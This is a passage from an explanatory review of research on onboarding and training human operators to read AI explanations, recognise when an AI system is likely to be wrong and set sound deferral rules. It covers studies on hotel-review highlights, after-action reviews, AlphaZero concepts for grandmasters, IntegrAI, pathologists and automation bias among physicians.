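Interviews held before the experiments suggest why the examples taught so little. Sixteen engineering graduate students thought aloud as they worked through a tutorial and 20 reviews. All 12 who saw selected examples were confused about why the display highlighted particular words, and they made up their own reasons to help them remember. Seven of the 12 matched words from memory. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Some students arrived at a sound idea, such as distrusting a review with nothing specific in it, but another decided that nobody would bother to write more than five lines.

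An invented reason may help someone remember a word, but it is a poor guide to whether the word matters in a new review. Practice doesn't reliably solve this. In Baer and colleagues' line-chart experiment, most people shown accurate heatmaps still could not name the deciding pattern.

People may have struggled to remember all the patterns, so Lai and colleagues tested whether seeing highlights during the task would help. They gave another 480 people, in six groups, the guidelines and spaced examples, then gave five of the groups extra help while they judged the reviews. Single-colour highlights, which showed which words mattered but not in which direction, did not significantly improve accuracy. Red and green highlights raised it to about 70 per cent. Adding the model's answer, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy brought no significant further gain.

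Everyone in this experiment had the tutorial, so the rise from about 60 to about 70 per cent measures the value of the coloured highlights, not whether the tutorial made people better at reading them. The colours also nearly reveal the model's answer, because a person could do fairly well by comparing the amounts of red and green without knowing why any word was red.

With red and green highlights, 26 of 320 people beat the model on their 20 reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the experiment without help. This is encouraging, but with only 20 reviews each, some of them could have done so by luck.

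The best evidence for training comes from the last experiment, in which all 480 people had highlights but only half had first studied a set of spaced examples. The researchers also varied where the highlights came from:

- The simple model used so far adds up a fixed weight for each word, and those weights set the red and green.
- BERT, a more complex language model, was more accurate at 90.9 per cent. A method called LIME produced red and green highlights for it by fitting a simple model to its behaviour around each review.
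- BERT's attention weights, numbers the model uses internally to combine words, produced highlights in one colour.

Training improved accuracy with all three types of highlight. People were most accurate with the simple model's highlights, followed by LIME and then attention, even though the simple model was itself less accurate. The type of highlight accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in people's scores, and training for about 5 per cent. An organisation with an unhelpful display may therefore gain more from replacing it than from training people to read it.

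These results still don't show whether training makes explanations more useful, because Lai and colleagues compared trained and untrained people with highlights in one experiment and without them in another. Training had a clear effect in the experiment with highlights, while spaced examples had no significant effect in the one without. This could be because training helps people use highlights. But the comparison with highlights also pooled three times as many people on each side, which made a small effect easier to detect.

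The two sets of BERT highlights also show that a highlight depends on the method that produced it as well as on the model. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that puts several attribution methods side by side with rules taken from the same model, so that users can see where they disagree. Colour shows how strongly a range of values counts for or against an output, while the size of a square shows how many of the model's rules use that range, so it is easy to mistake a large square for a large effect. Three specialists tried the display, and the one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions. Three people are too few to show how common this difficulty is, but a richer explanation clearly gives operators more to learn.

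### Learning the task and judging the model

Someone who studies the model's highlights may learn from them how to spot fake reviews better. An operator also has to know when to accept the model's answer. These skills overlap, but a person can have one without the other. An experienced reviewer may be good at spotting fake reviews without knowing where the model goes wrong. An operator may know that the model fails on, for example, very short reviews, but be unable to classify those reviews either.

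The tutorials mostly taught the task. The model had classified every tutorial example correctly, so learners never saw it make a mistake. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that tutorials should show a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

For example, a model trained only on reviews of Chicago hotels might treat the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake in a review of a New York hotel. There, the word could be a specific comparison by someone who has stayed in both cities. A person who had memorised "Chicago means fake" would repeat the error, while someone who knew why the word was suspicious could correct it. The experiments did not test this, because all the reviews came from the same set of Chicago hotels.

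Overall accuracy also can't distinguish skill at the task from skill at judging the model. Training on the task might improve operators' judgements when the model is absent, while training to judge the model should make them better at choosing which advice to accept or at finding flaws in the model's reasoning.

### After-Action Review for AI

A group at Oregon State University used computer strategy games to work on finding flaws in AI systems. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group came to this work. In an early experiment, 124 people watched an AI system make 14 decisions in a simple game. Before each decision, they predicted what the system would do. Afterwards, some saw a heatmap, a chart of the rewards the system expected, or both. People who saw both described the system significantly better than people who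 saw no explanation. But no group showed signs of getting better at predicting the system's moves over the 14 decisions, so repeated exposure to explanations did not amount to training.

The researchers concluded that people were having to invent a method for studying the explanations while they were also trying to understand the system. They adapted a method from the US Army, which has held after-action reviews of its training exercises since the 1970s. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, set out seven steps for a facilitator and one or more assessors:

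1. The facilitator explains the domain, such as the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI system is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what should happen.
4. An assessor identifies what did happen.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor writes down what the decision has taught them.
7. After the last decision, an assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

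The assessors predict the system's action before they see it. Dodge and colleagues wanted them to form their own view of the right action instead of going along with the system, and to explain the system's behaviour to themselves.

Khanna and colleagues tested the method with 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an AI system lose a game based on *StarCraft II* and looked for problems in its reasoning at two points. Everyone had a 30- to 40-minute tutorial and saw the same explanation, a branching diagram of the moves the system had evaluated and their predicted results. Thirty-three participants worked through the review questions and could label the problems they found, while the other 32 searched in their own way.

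The diagram contained ten known faults. The system had made errors like these by itself, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice. In one, the system predicted that it would face two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them, at a rate of one per round. A player who knows the rules can see that this is impossible without knowing anything about machine learning.

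| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Precision rose, whereas it tends to fall when people find more faults by reporting more of everything. Khanna and colleagues describe people who used the review as almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. Average recall was about three times as high with the review.

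Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and more than four in five of their reports did not match any fault. They also spent longer on the task, so extra effort may explain part of the gain. Because they answered the review questions throughout, the experiment doesn't show what they would have found a week later without them. The method is best understood as a procedure for careful inspection, which may or may not teach a lasting skill.

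The review also takes more time than an operator has while an alarm is sounding. Participants could spend up to 40 minutes on one decision. At the chemical plant, the review would suit a monthly meeting about past pump alarms better than the night shift.

Software may shorten the work. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents a tool for people who carry out missions with an AI system. It plays back synchronised videos from the person's and the system's points of view, and a language model answers questions about what the system was doing, using documents about the system and a timed record of events. In one example, a user asks which part of its decision procedure the system was following when it kept repeating an unnecessary action. The language model's answers are also AI explanations, so the user must also judge a second system,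 though they can compare its answers with the video.

### Rules with their exceptions

After-action reviews leave people to find a system's faults for themselves, whereas cognitive tutorials describe its tendencies, including typical failures, before learners practise. Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and others developed this approach, and Linja (2023) built a version around written rules in the doctoral dissertation *Explicit Rule Learning*.

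The learner begins with a "rule card", which gives a pattern in the system's behaviour as an if-then sentence, the probability that the pattern holds, and the reason for it. Examples show cases where the rule applies and cases just beyond its limits. The learner then predicts what the system will do in new situations. After each prediction, they find out whether they were right and, if not, how they should have applied the rule.

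For the pump, a card might give this invented rule: "If the vibration sensor has been refitted that day, a bearing alarm is false about half the time." An operator couldn't learn this from any single attribution, because it describes the system's behaviour over many cases. It can therefore help even when the explanation of the current alarm looks sensible.

Linja argues that learners given only examples have to work out for themselves which features matter, how much they matter and how they are related. The confused students in the hotel study fit this description well. But written guidelines did not produce detectably better accuracy than examples in that study, which limits the argument. Rule cards may do better because they combine rules with examples and practice.

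Linja first tried the method on a program that reads handwritten digits, then on Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. Participants trained with rule cards predicted the car's actions better. Predicting a system's actions is closer to judging the system than spotting fake reviews is, because a driver who expects the car to hesitate or choose the wrong lane can prepare to take over. However, predicting the car's actions in a study differs from making decisions while driving.

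Written rules also go out of date because they describe a particular version of a system. Someone has to find the patterns before anyone can teach them.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

Most people in these studies were novices at the task, at AI or at both. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) instead studied four of the strongest chess players in the world, including current and former world champions. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. The researchers wanted to know whether it used concepts that human players lacked, and whether experts could learn them.

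AlphaZero compares many possible sequences of moves before it plays. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that were stronger along the sequence it preferred than along worse ones. Each pattern is a list of numbers, v, that satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step t, where zₜ⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred sequence and zₜ⁻ its activity along a worse one. Among the lists that meet this condition, the method takes the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, which keeps most of them at zero. For patterns that AlphaZero seems to avoid, the inequality runs the other way.

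Many such patterns are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, which ruled out 97.6 per cent. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because they did not distinguish AlphaZero's games well enough from human ones.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

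| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four players went from 25 to 47 per cent. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and four people are too few to show more than that. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the improvement could also have come from easier new puzzles or from the players simply learning to look for stranger moves than usual.

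Like the students in the hotel study, the grandmasters had to supply their own reasons for what they saw. They were much better placed to do so, because a chess player can test an idea by working out what happens next, while nobody can test a theory about "Chicago" by rereading the review. One grandmaster had preferred a natural developing move with a bishop. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the player explained that its odder bishop move was clever because it provoked a weakening pawn advance.

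Expertise could also hinder learning. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on more familiar strategies. In one position, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because the opponent could reply by holding on to extra material. In AlphaZero's assessment, that reply left the opponent's rook badly placed.

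The study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable because AlphaZero plays chess much better than people do, but it means the grandmasters could only score by agreeing with it. They may have become better at chess, but the puzzles did not test whether they could recognise a bad move by AlphaZero.

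## Training operators to know when the model is wrong

Operators who can read a system's explanations still have to decide when to accept its answers. The rule they use to decide is called their deferral rule. Everyone who works with an AI system has one, even if they can't put it into words or it is only "accept the answer unless it looks silly". Onboarding can teach a better rule by showing operators the kinds of cases in which the system fails. Unlike the tutorials on hotel reviews, this kind of onboarding assumes that operators already know the task.

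### What a good deferral rule is worth

Suppose a pump operator judges 70 per cent of warnings correctly, whatever the pump is doing. The AI system judges 95 per cent correctly when the pump is running at a steady speed, but only 40 per cent when it is starting up. Each condition accounts for half of all warnings.

| Constructed example: who decides | Steady running | Start-up | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
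| The AI, always | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| The operator, always | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The AI for steady running, the operator for start-up | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| The operator for steady running, the AI for start-up | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The operator and the AI are about equally good overall, but dividing the work correctly between them gives a score 12.5 points higher than the better of the two achieves alone, without anyone becoming better at diagnosing pumps. An operator who applied the rule imperfectly, mistaking one warning in five for the other kind, would still score 77 per cent.

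Because the rule applies to whole groups of cases, an operator who follows it accepts the AI's answer for every pump running steadily, including the 5 per cent of cases where the answer is wrong. To catch those errors, the operator needs evidence about the individual case, which an explanation might provide.

### The formal model

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. The AI system receives a case x and produces an answer π(x). It also sends the operator a message a, which may contain the answer and an explanation. The operator has their own view of the case, z, which can include facts the system lacks, such as a repair that afternoon. Two functions describe what the operator does:

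- h(z, a) is the answer the operator would give on their own judgement.
- r(z, a) is the deferral rule. It equals 1 if the operator lets the AI's answer stand and 0 if they give their own.

The team loss is the average cost of the final answers,

L = E[ r(z, a) · ℓ(π(x), y) + (1 − r(z, a)) · ℓ(h(z, a), y) ]

where y is the right answer, ℓ is the cost of giving a particular answer when y is right, and E is the average over all cases. If every mistake costs 1, the loss is simply the error rate. For the pump operator who defers correctly it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175, which matches the 82.5 per cent in the table. A plant could also give a missed failure a higher cost than a needless shutdown, and the best rule would change accordingly.

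An operator should defer to the AI on any case where their own expected loss is at least as large as the AI's. Frequent AI errors are therefore not enough reason to overrule it. If the operator were right about only 35 per cent of start-up warnings, they should accept the AI's answers there too, even though those answers are often wrong.

Training is supposed to change r but not h. Mozannar and colleagues justify this assumption by restricting the model to experts, whose skill at the task is already settled. The model fits newcomers less well, since they might learn the task from the same examples.

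Drawing on research in cognitive science, the researchers assumed that people decide when to defer to the AI by recalling similar cases and doing what was right in those. Each remembered case has an action, "defer" or "answer yourself", and a threshold for how similar a new case must be before the memory applies. When several memories apply, they count as votes, and closer matches count for more. Suppose a new pump warning has a similarity of 0.9 to a case where the operator should have overruled the AI, and 0.6 to a case where they should have accepted its answer. If both pass their thresholds, the operator overrules the AI. If no memory applies, the operator falls back on an earlier habit, such as deferring whenever they feel unsure.

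The threshold determines how widely an operator applies a lesson. After one false alarm during start-up, an operator might conclude that the AI is unreliable for that pump on that day, for all pumps during start-up, or for all pumps at all times. Only the second is right, but the operator can't tell that from one example.

### Choosing the examples

A trainer can show only a few examples, so each should correct as many future decisions as possible. The method of Mozannar and colleagues picks examples from a set of past cases for which the right action is known. Starting with no examples, a program calculates how much the team loss would fall if the operator learned one more example and the region of similar cases around it. It adds the example and region that reduce the loss most, then repeats the process.

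Suppose one example would correct the operator's action in 20 past cases, a second in 15 and a third in 8. The program picks the first. If 10 of the second example's 15 cases lie in the region the first already covers, the second would correct only 5 more, so the program picks the third next.

This is the same kind of shortcut as the one SP-LIME uses to choose reviews, and it has a similar guarantee. If D is the set the program chooses, D* the best possible set of the same size, and ∅ no examples at all, then

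L(D) ≤ (1 − 1/e) · L(D*) + (1/e) · L(∅)

The program therefore achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible reduction in loss. For example, suppose a pump operator never defers before training and so has an error rate of 30 per cent. If the best set of examples would lower this to 17.5 per cent, the program's set will lower it to 22.1 per cent or less.

The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions. Every case inside a region must have the same right action, and the operator must learn exactly where each region ends. The program must also measure similarity the way the operator does and use the operator's true error rate on each kind of case. Finally, the inequality applies to the past cases the program chose from, so it doesn't cover new cases of a different kind.

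The researchers tested what happens when some of this knowledge is missing, using simulated learners who relied on the AI too much. With full information and 30 examples, the learners were 6.4 points less accurate than a perfect deferral rule. The gap was 6.9 points when the program did not know the learners' initial habits, and 13.5 points when it did not know where they made mistakes, not much better than the 16.7 points with no teaching. Trainers who teach a deferral rule should therefore measure the operators' errors as well as the AI's.

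### Teaching each example

An operator who only looks at an example may learn the wrong region from it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore take the operator through four stages for each one:

1. **Test.** The operator handles the case and either gives an answer or leaves it to the AI.
2. **Feedback.** The operator sees the right answer, the AI's answer and whether deferring was the better choice.
3. **Contrasting examples.** The operator sees two more cases near the edge of the region, one just inside it and one just outside, where the right action is the opposite. A list of features describes the region as a whole.
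4. **Written lesson.** The operator writes a sentence that describes the region and what to do there.

For the pump, the contrasting cases might be one warning ten seconds before the motor reached full speed and one ten seconds after. Together they suggest that motor speed is what matters, which neither case would suggest alone. Writing down the lesson makes operators commit to a conclusion and gives them a list of rules to consult later.

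### The experiment with 150 people

The researchers tried the method on 150 online workers in the United States, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers had removed a sentence from each passage to make the questions harder. The workers could type an answer or press a button to let the AI answer for them.

The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music, plants or soccer, and always wrong on the others. The researchers first examined a real question-answering model, but found only a few small regions where it tended to fail. They built a simulated one so they would know the correct lessons. A real system's weaknesses may not be so easy to put into words, which is a serious limit on the approach.

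The 150 people were divided at random into three groups of 50:

- One group went through the four stages with nine teaching questions.
- A comparison group also answered nine questions and wrote lessons, but saw LIME word highlights instead of contrasting cases. It then looked through nine more highlighted examples.
- An untaught group went straight to the test, where it could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

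The two taught groups could not see the AI's answers during the test, so they had to rely on what they had learned, though their written lessons stayed on the screen. Everyone answered 15 test questions, and the AI would get seven of them right and eight wrong. The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the right one.

| Average | Four-stage teaching | LIME teaching | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
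|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

Four-stage teaching produced almost the same overall score as no teaching. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the untaught group had an advantage, because it could compare the AI's answer with the passage. That is a fair defence, but it means the experiment can't show how much teaching adds when both groups see the AI's answer, as operators do in most real work.

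The taught group did better than the untaught group on the questions it kept and worse on those it left to the AI. Both differences were statistically significant. Part of the second difference may be because people who could see that the AI agreed with them pressed the button to save typing. But the taught group's score of 50.7 on the questions it left to the AI is poor even without that comparison. The AI alone scored 46.7, so pressing the button at random would have scored about as well. The taught group seems to have learned which questions to keep, perhaps because people could tell which ones they found easy, but hardly learned which ones the AI would get right.

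### Why accurate lessons do not explain the higher scores

A correct lesson had to name the topic the AI was bad at, as in "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Only 25 of the 50 people in the four-stage group wrote accurate lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question. For example, one person decided that the AI was bad at comparing the release dates of media. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In the LIME group, 14 of 50 wrote accurate lessons, so the contrasting cases and region descriptions probably helped.

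People who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the four-stage group. The nine-point difference may not be an effect of the lesson, because people were not randomly assigned to write accurate ones. Those who did may have read more carefully, tried harder or been better at this sort of question, and any of these would have raised their scores without the lesson.

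The detailed scores make this explanation more likely. A lesson about the AI's weak topics should help people choose which questions to leave to the AI, but on the questions they left to it, the two halves of the group scored 53.4 and 50.0, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap was larger on questions people answered themselves, where the scores were 73.9 and 60.6. Knowing the AI's weak topics might have widened that gap by helping people keep the right questions, but being a better reader would also have widened it.

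People often did not follow a correct rule even when it was on the screen. A better test would give the correct lesson in words to a random half of the participants, so that the two halves differed only in whether they received it.

### IntegrAI

Half the participants had failed to describe the regions, so the next version of the method wrote the descriptions for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presented this version as IntegrAI, a program that also finds the regions.

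The program starts with records of people doing the task alone and with the AI, which show where people err and when they tend to rely on the AI. It represents each case as a point in a space where similar cases lie close together. It then searches for regions in which one action, either using the AI or ignoring it, would improve on what people already do. Each region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same action should be right for most of its cases.

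A language model then describes each region from a sample of cases inside and outside it. The program looks for counterexamples by picking the outside case that most resembles the description and the inside case that least resembles it. The language model uses these to revise the description, and the cycle repeats. The outside cases make the wording more precise. For a set of photographs that all contained an apple, the program produced "fruit" without outside cases and "apple" with them.

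The operator first gets a short summary of the system, called a human-AI card. It lists the AI's inputs, the source of its training data, and how accurate the AI and people are on average and on particular kinds of case. The operator then takes a lesson on each region, trying a case, getting feedback, and then seeing the description of the region, the recommended action and more examples. At the end, the operator repeats any lessons they got wrong.

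The researchers tested this with two real AI models. In one study, about 50 people in each condition looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, with 20 photographs per person. In the other, participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 school and professional subjects, with help from GPT-3.5. Everyone who worked with an AI saw the card, and some also saw, beside each case, IntegrAI's recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

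| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After onboarding, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic light task, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 points (the paper's summary gives 5.2), a statistically significant gain after correcting for multiple comparisons. With onboarding, people using the AI were also more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, which human-AI teams often don't manage.

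It is less clear that the descriptions of the regions produced this gain. A simpler form of onboarding, which gave practice and feedback on regions found by another method but did not describe them, reached 80.4 per cent. The remaining difference of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. The descriptions were also vague and overlapped a good deal. One region consisted of city streets and highways "with typical traffic conditions and without severe weather conditions", which a driver would struggle to turn into a rule, and several others were nearly as hard to tell apart.

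On the multiple-choice questions, onboarding had no effect. Recommendations without onboarding lowered accuracy by about five points and added six seconds per question. The researchers call this a weakly significant negative effect, but after the correction a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence of harm is only suggestive. They suspect that onboarding added little because GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which already warned people to be careful.

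Another likely reason is that GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the people using it. It was right nearly three-quarters of the time, while people on their own were right about half the time. Even on subjects where GPT-3.5 was weak, many people would have been weaker still, so knowing about its weakness would not have given them a better answer.

### Failures worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, went back to the multiple-choice result to find out what had gone wrong. A pattern of failure is worth teaching, they argue, if it has high enough values on two measures:

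- **Coverage** is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern.
- **The error ratio** is the number of wrong answers among cases that fit the pattern, divided by the number of right ones.

In the pump example, start-up warnings have a coverage of 92 per cent, because they account for 30 of the 32.5 errors in every 100 warnings. Their error ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. A category containing all warnings would have 100 per cent coverage but an error ratio of only 0.48, and would give the operator no way to tell good advice from bad.

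Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three. GPT-3.5 met this threshold in every mathematics subject in MMLU, so operators could have been taught to expect errors there. On a separate set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each required, GPT-3.5 had five teachable patterns, which covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2 per cent, so an operator who learned it perfectly would still have no warning of nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors.

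Both models are now old, and three others in the study had between four and seven patterns each, so the trend is not smooth. But a model that seldom fails can't have many large groups of cases on which it fails a third of the time. For such models, trainers may have to teach patterns with much lower error ratios. Stringham and colleagues think this could be worthwhile where mistakes are serious, as in medical diagnosis.

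The patterns existed, but IntegrAI had trouble finding them. The researchers rated how well its descriptions matched the known patterns on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Average ratings ranged from 2.4 to 3.25, depending on the model and the questions, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. Simply giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better, with averages of up to 4.5, though it did poorly in some cases.

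They then repeated the teaching with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 questions, participants said whether they would use the AI. They then studied IntegrAI's original descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and made the same decisions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at anticipating the AI's failures. The average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations) and very unlikely to be due to chance.

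There was no untaught group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice. The average also hides some striking losses:

| Subject | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

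Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not clearly fit. Vague wording can therefore turn an operator who was guessing into one who is confidently wrong about when to trust the system.

Stringham and colleagues argue that this is a better measure of teaching than the team's accuracy, because someone can correctly distrust the AI and still be unable to answer the question. It is a good measure of what people know about the AI, but not of whether they have a good deferral rule, which also depends on their own skill. In a subject that only just qualifies as a failure pattern, the AI is still right two times in three. The people in the 2023 study averaged 52.8 per cent on their own, and most would have lost marks by following the advice to avoid the AI there. The advice makes sense if they can look the answer up or ask a colleague.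 Onboarding for real work should include where to turn when neither the operator nor the AI is reliable.

### What pathologists wanted to know

For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI system that graded prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted onboarding to cover much more than the reasons for each result. They asked about the system's strengths and limits, what its designers had optimised it for, and its point of view, such as whether it graded cautiously or severely. They compared this information to what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions.

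*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai et al., 2021) reports that supplying this information was harder than expected. The pathologists wanted to know how the system handled difficulties such as crushed tissue, but the developers could not calculate this until they had labelled their images for those difficulties. Knowledge of the system's odder mistakes was scattered among the engineers. For example, it sometimes marked half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do.

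The pathologists could not tell what to do from accuracy figures alone. When they thought a case was grade group 2, they wanted to know how likely they were to be grading it too severely, and how likely the AI was to be doing so. The developers compared the system with general pathologists and found that it was especially good at telling grade group 1, the mildest, from group 2. They then wrote a deferral rule saying that a pathologist who is unsure between groups 1 and 2 should consider the AI's answer carefully if it is group 1, because the pathologist may be about to grade the case too severely.

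This rule uses both z and a from the formal model, so it applies only when the pathologist has a particular doubt and the AI gives a particular answer. It is much narrower than "trust the AI on mild cancers", and the pathologist can more easily recognise when it applies.

Twenty pathologists received the material and then graded biopsies over eight weeks, with and without the AI. Seventeen completed a survey afterwards, and nine of them mentioned the rule when asked what they had found valuable. The nine were right in 78 per cent of cases with the AI, while the others were right in 72 per cent. Without the AI, the figures were 71 and 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

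As with the written lessons, people sorted themselves into these groups, and Cai and colleagues warn that their comparison, made after the study, can't establish cause. The evidence is still somewhat stronger than for the written lessons, because the two groups had similar skill without the AI. But the pathologists who remembered the rule may have been more interested in the AI to begin with.

Nearly half did not mention the rule, even though they received a weekly summary of the material. One said it was hard to absorb everything before seeing the tools in use. A reminder when the rule applies might work better than a longer introduction, although IntegrAI's on-screen recommendations suggest that reminders can also get in the way.

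Interest in the subject has continued, but there is little agreement on how onboarding should work. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) write in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* that it is still poorly understood how to introduce AI systems and their explanations to people without technical backgrounds. They interviewed 12 health professionals and four students on the question.

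### Operators who misjudge their own skill

Some of the pathologists said that onboarding had made them aware of their own tendency to overgrade. This matters because a deferral rule compares the operator's error rate with the AI's, and an operator can be mistaken about either. Suppose the pump operator knows exactly how good the AI is but believes their own answers are right 97 per cent of the time. They will never defer, and will score 70 per cent instead of 82.5. If they believe their own answers are right only 35 per cent of the time, they will always defer and score 67.5.

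Operators don't need a precise estimate of their own accuracy, though. Any estimate between 40 and 95 per cent leads them to the right rule, because it places their accuracy on the correct side of the AI's in both kinds of case. If the AI were instead right 75 per cent of the time in steady running and 65 per cent at start-up, the estimate would have to fall between those two figures. But a perfect rule would then raise accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over working alone, so a mistake would also do less harm. Simulations by Mozannar and colleagues fit this reasoning, since the program could misjudge the learner's error rates by up to 25 percentage points with no noticeable loss.

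In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), Delft University of Technology researchers He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested a tutorial meant to correct people's misjudgements of their own skill. Among the 249 participants, those who overestimated their performance tended to rely on the AI too little. The tutorial gave them a more accurate view of their skill and improved their reliance, but it could make reliance worse for people who had underestimated themselves. Trainers would therefore do well to test each operator's skill and ask them to estimate it before trying to correct their confidence.

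## Why trained operators still accept wrong advice

An operator can know that an AI system makes mistakes, and even know roughly where it makes them, and still accept a wrong answer when it appears on the screen. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Training might reduce this tendency, but different kinds of training protect against different errors:

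- A pump operator with general AI literacy knows that any alarm could be false, but not which one.
- Onboarding can warn the operator that alarms during start-up are often wrong, but it can't cover a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.
- Practice with failures exposes the operator to wrong advice during training. By missing an error, the operator finds out what they should have checked.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

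*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) mainly tested how well AI literacy protects against automation bias. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

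Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those offered flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the average loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70 per cent of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

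Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these physicians safe from bad advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant was trained. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or more.

Other trials don't settle this either. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025, 58 trained physicians scored 71.4 per cent with a language model and 42.6 per cent without one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises an American trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without. Training may not explain the larger gain in Pakistan, because the American physicians did far better without help, which left the model much less to add, and neither trial compared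 trained physicians with untrained ones.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the 2025 trial that its effect resembles that of any inaccurate information. Physicians might have done just as badly if a colleague or a textbook had given them the same wrong answers. The trial's design gives this reply some support. The comparison group received correct answers for all six cases, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. A physician who recognized all three errors but did not know the correct diagnoses would still have scored lower than one who had been given those diagnoses.

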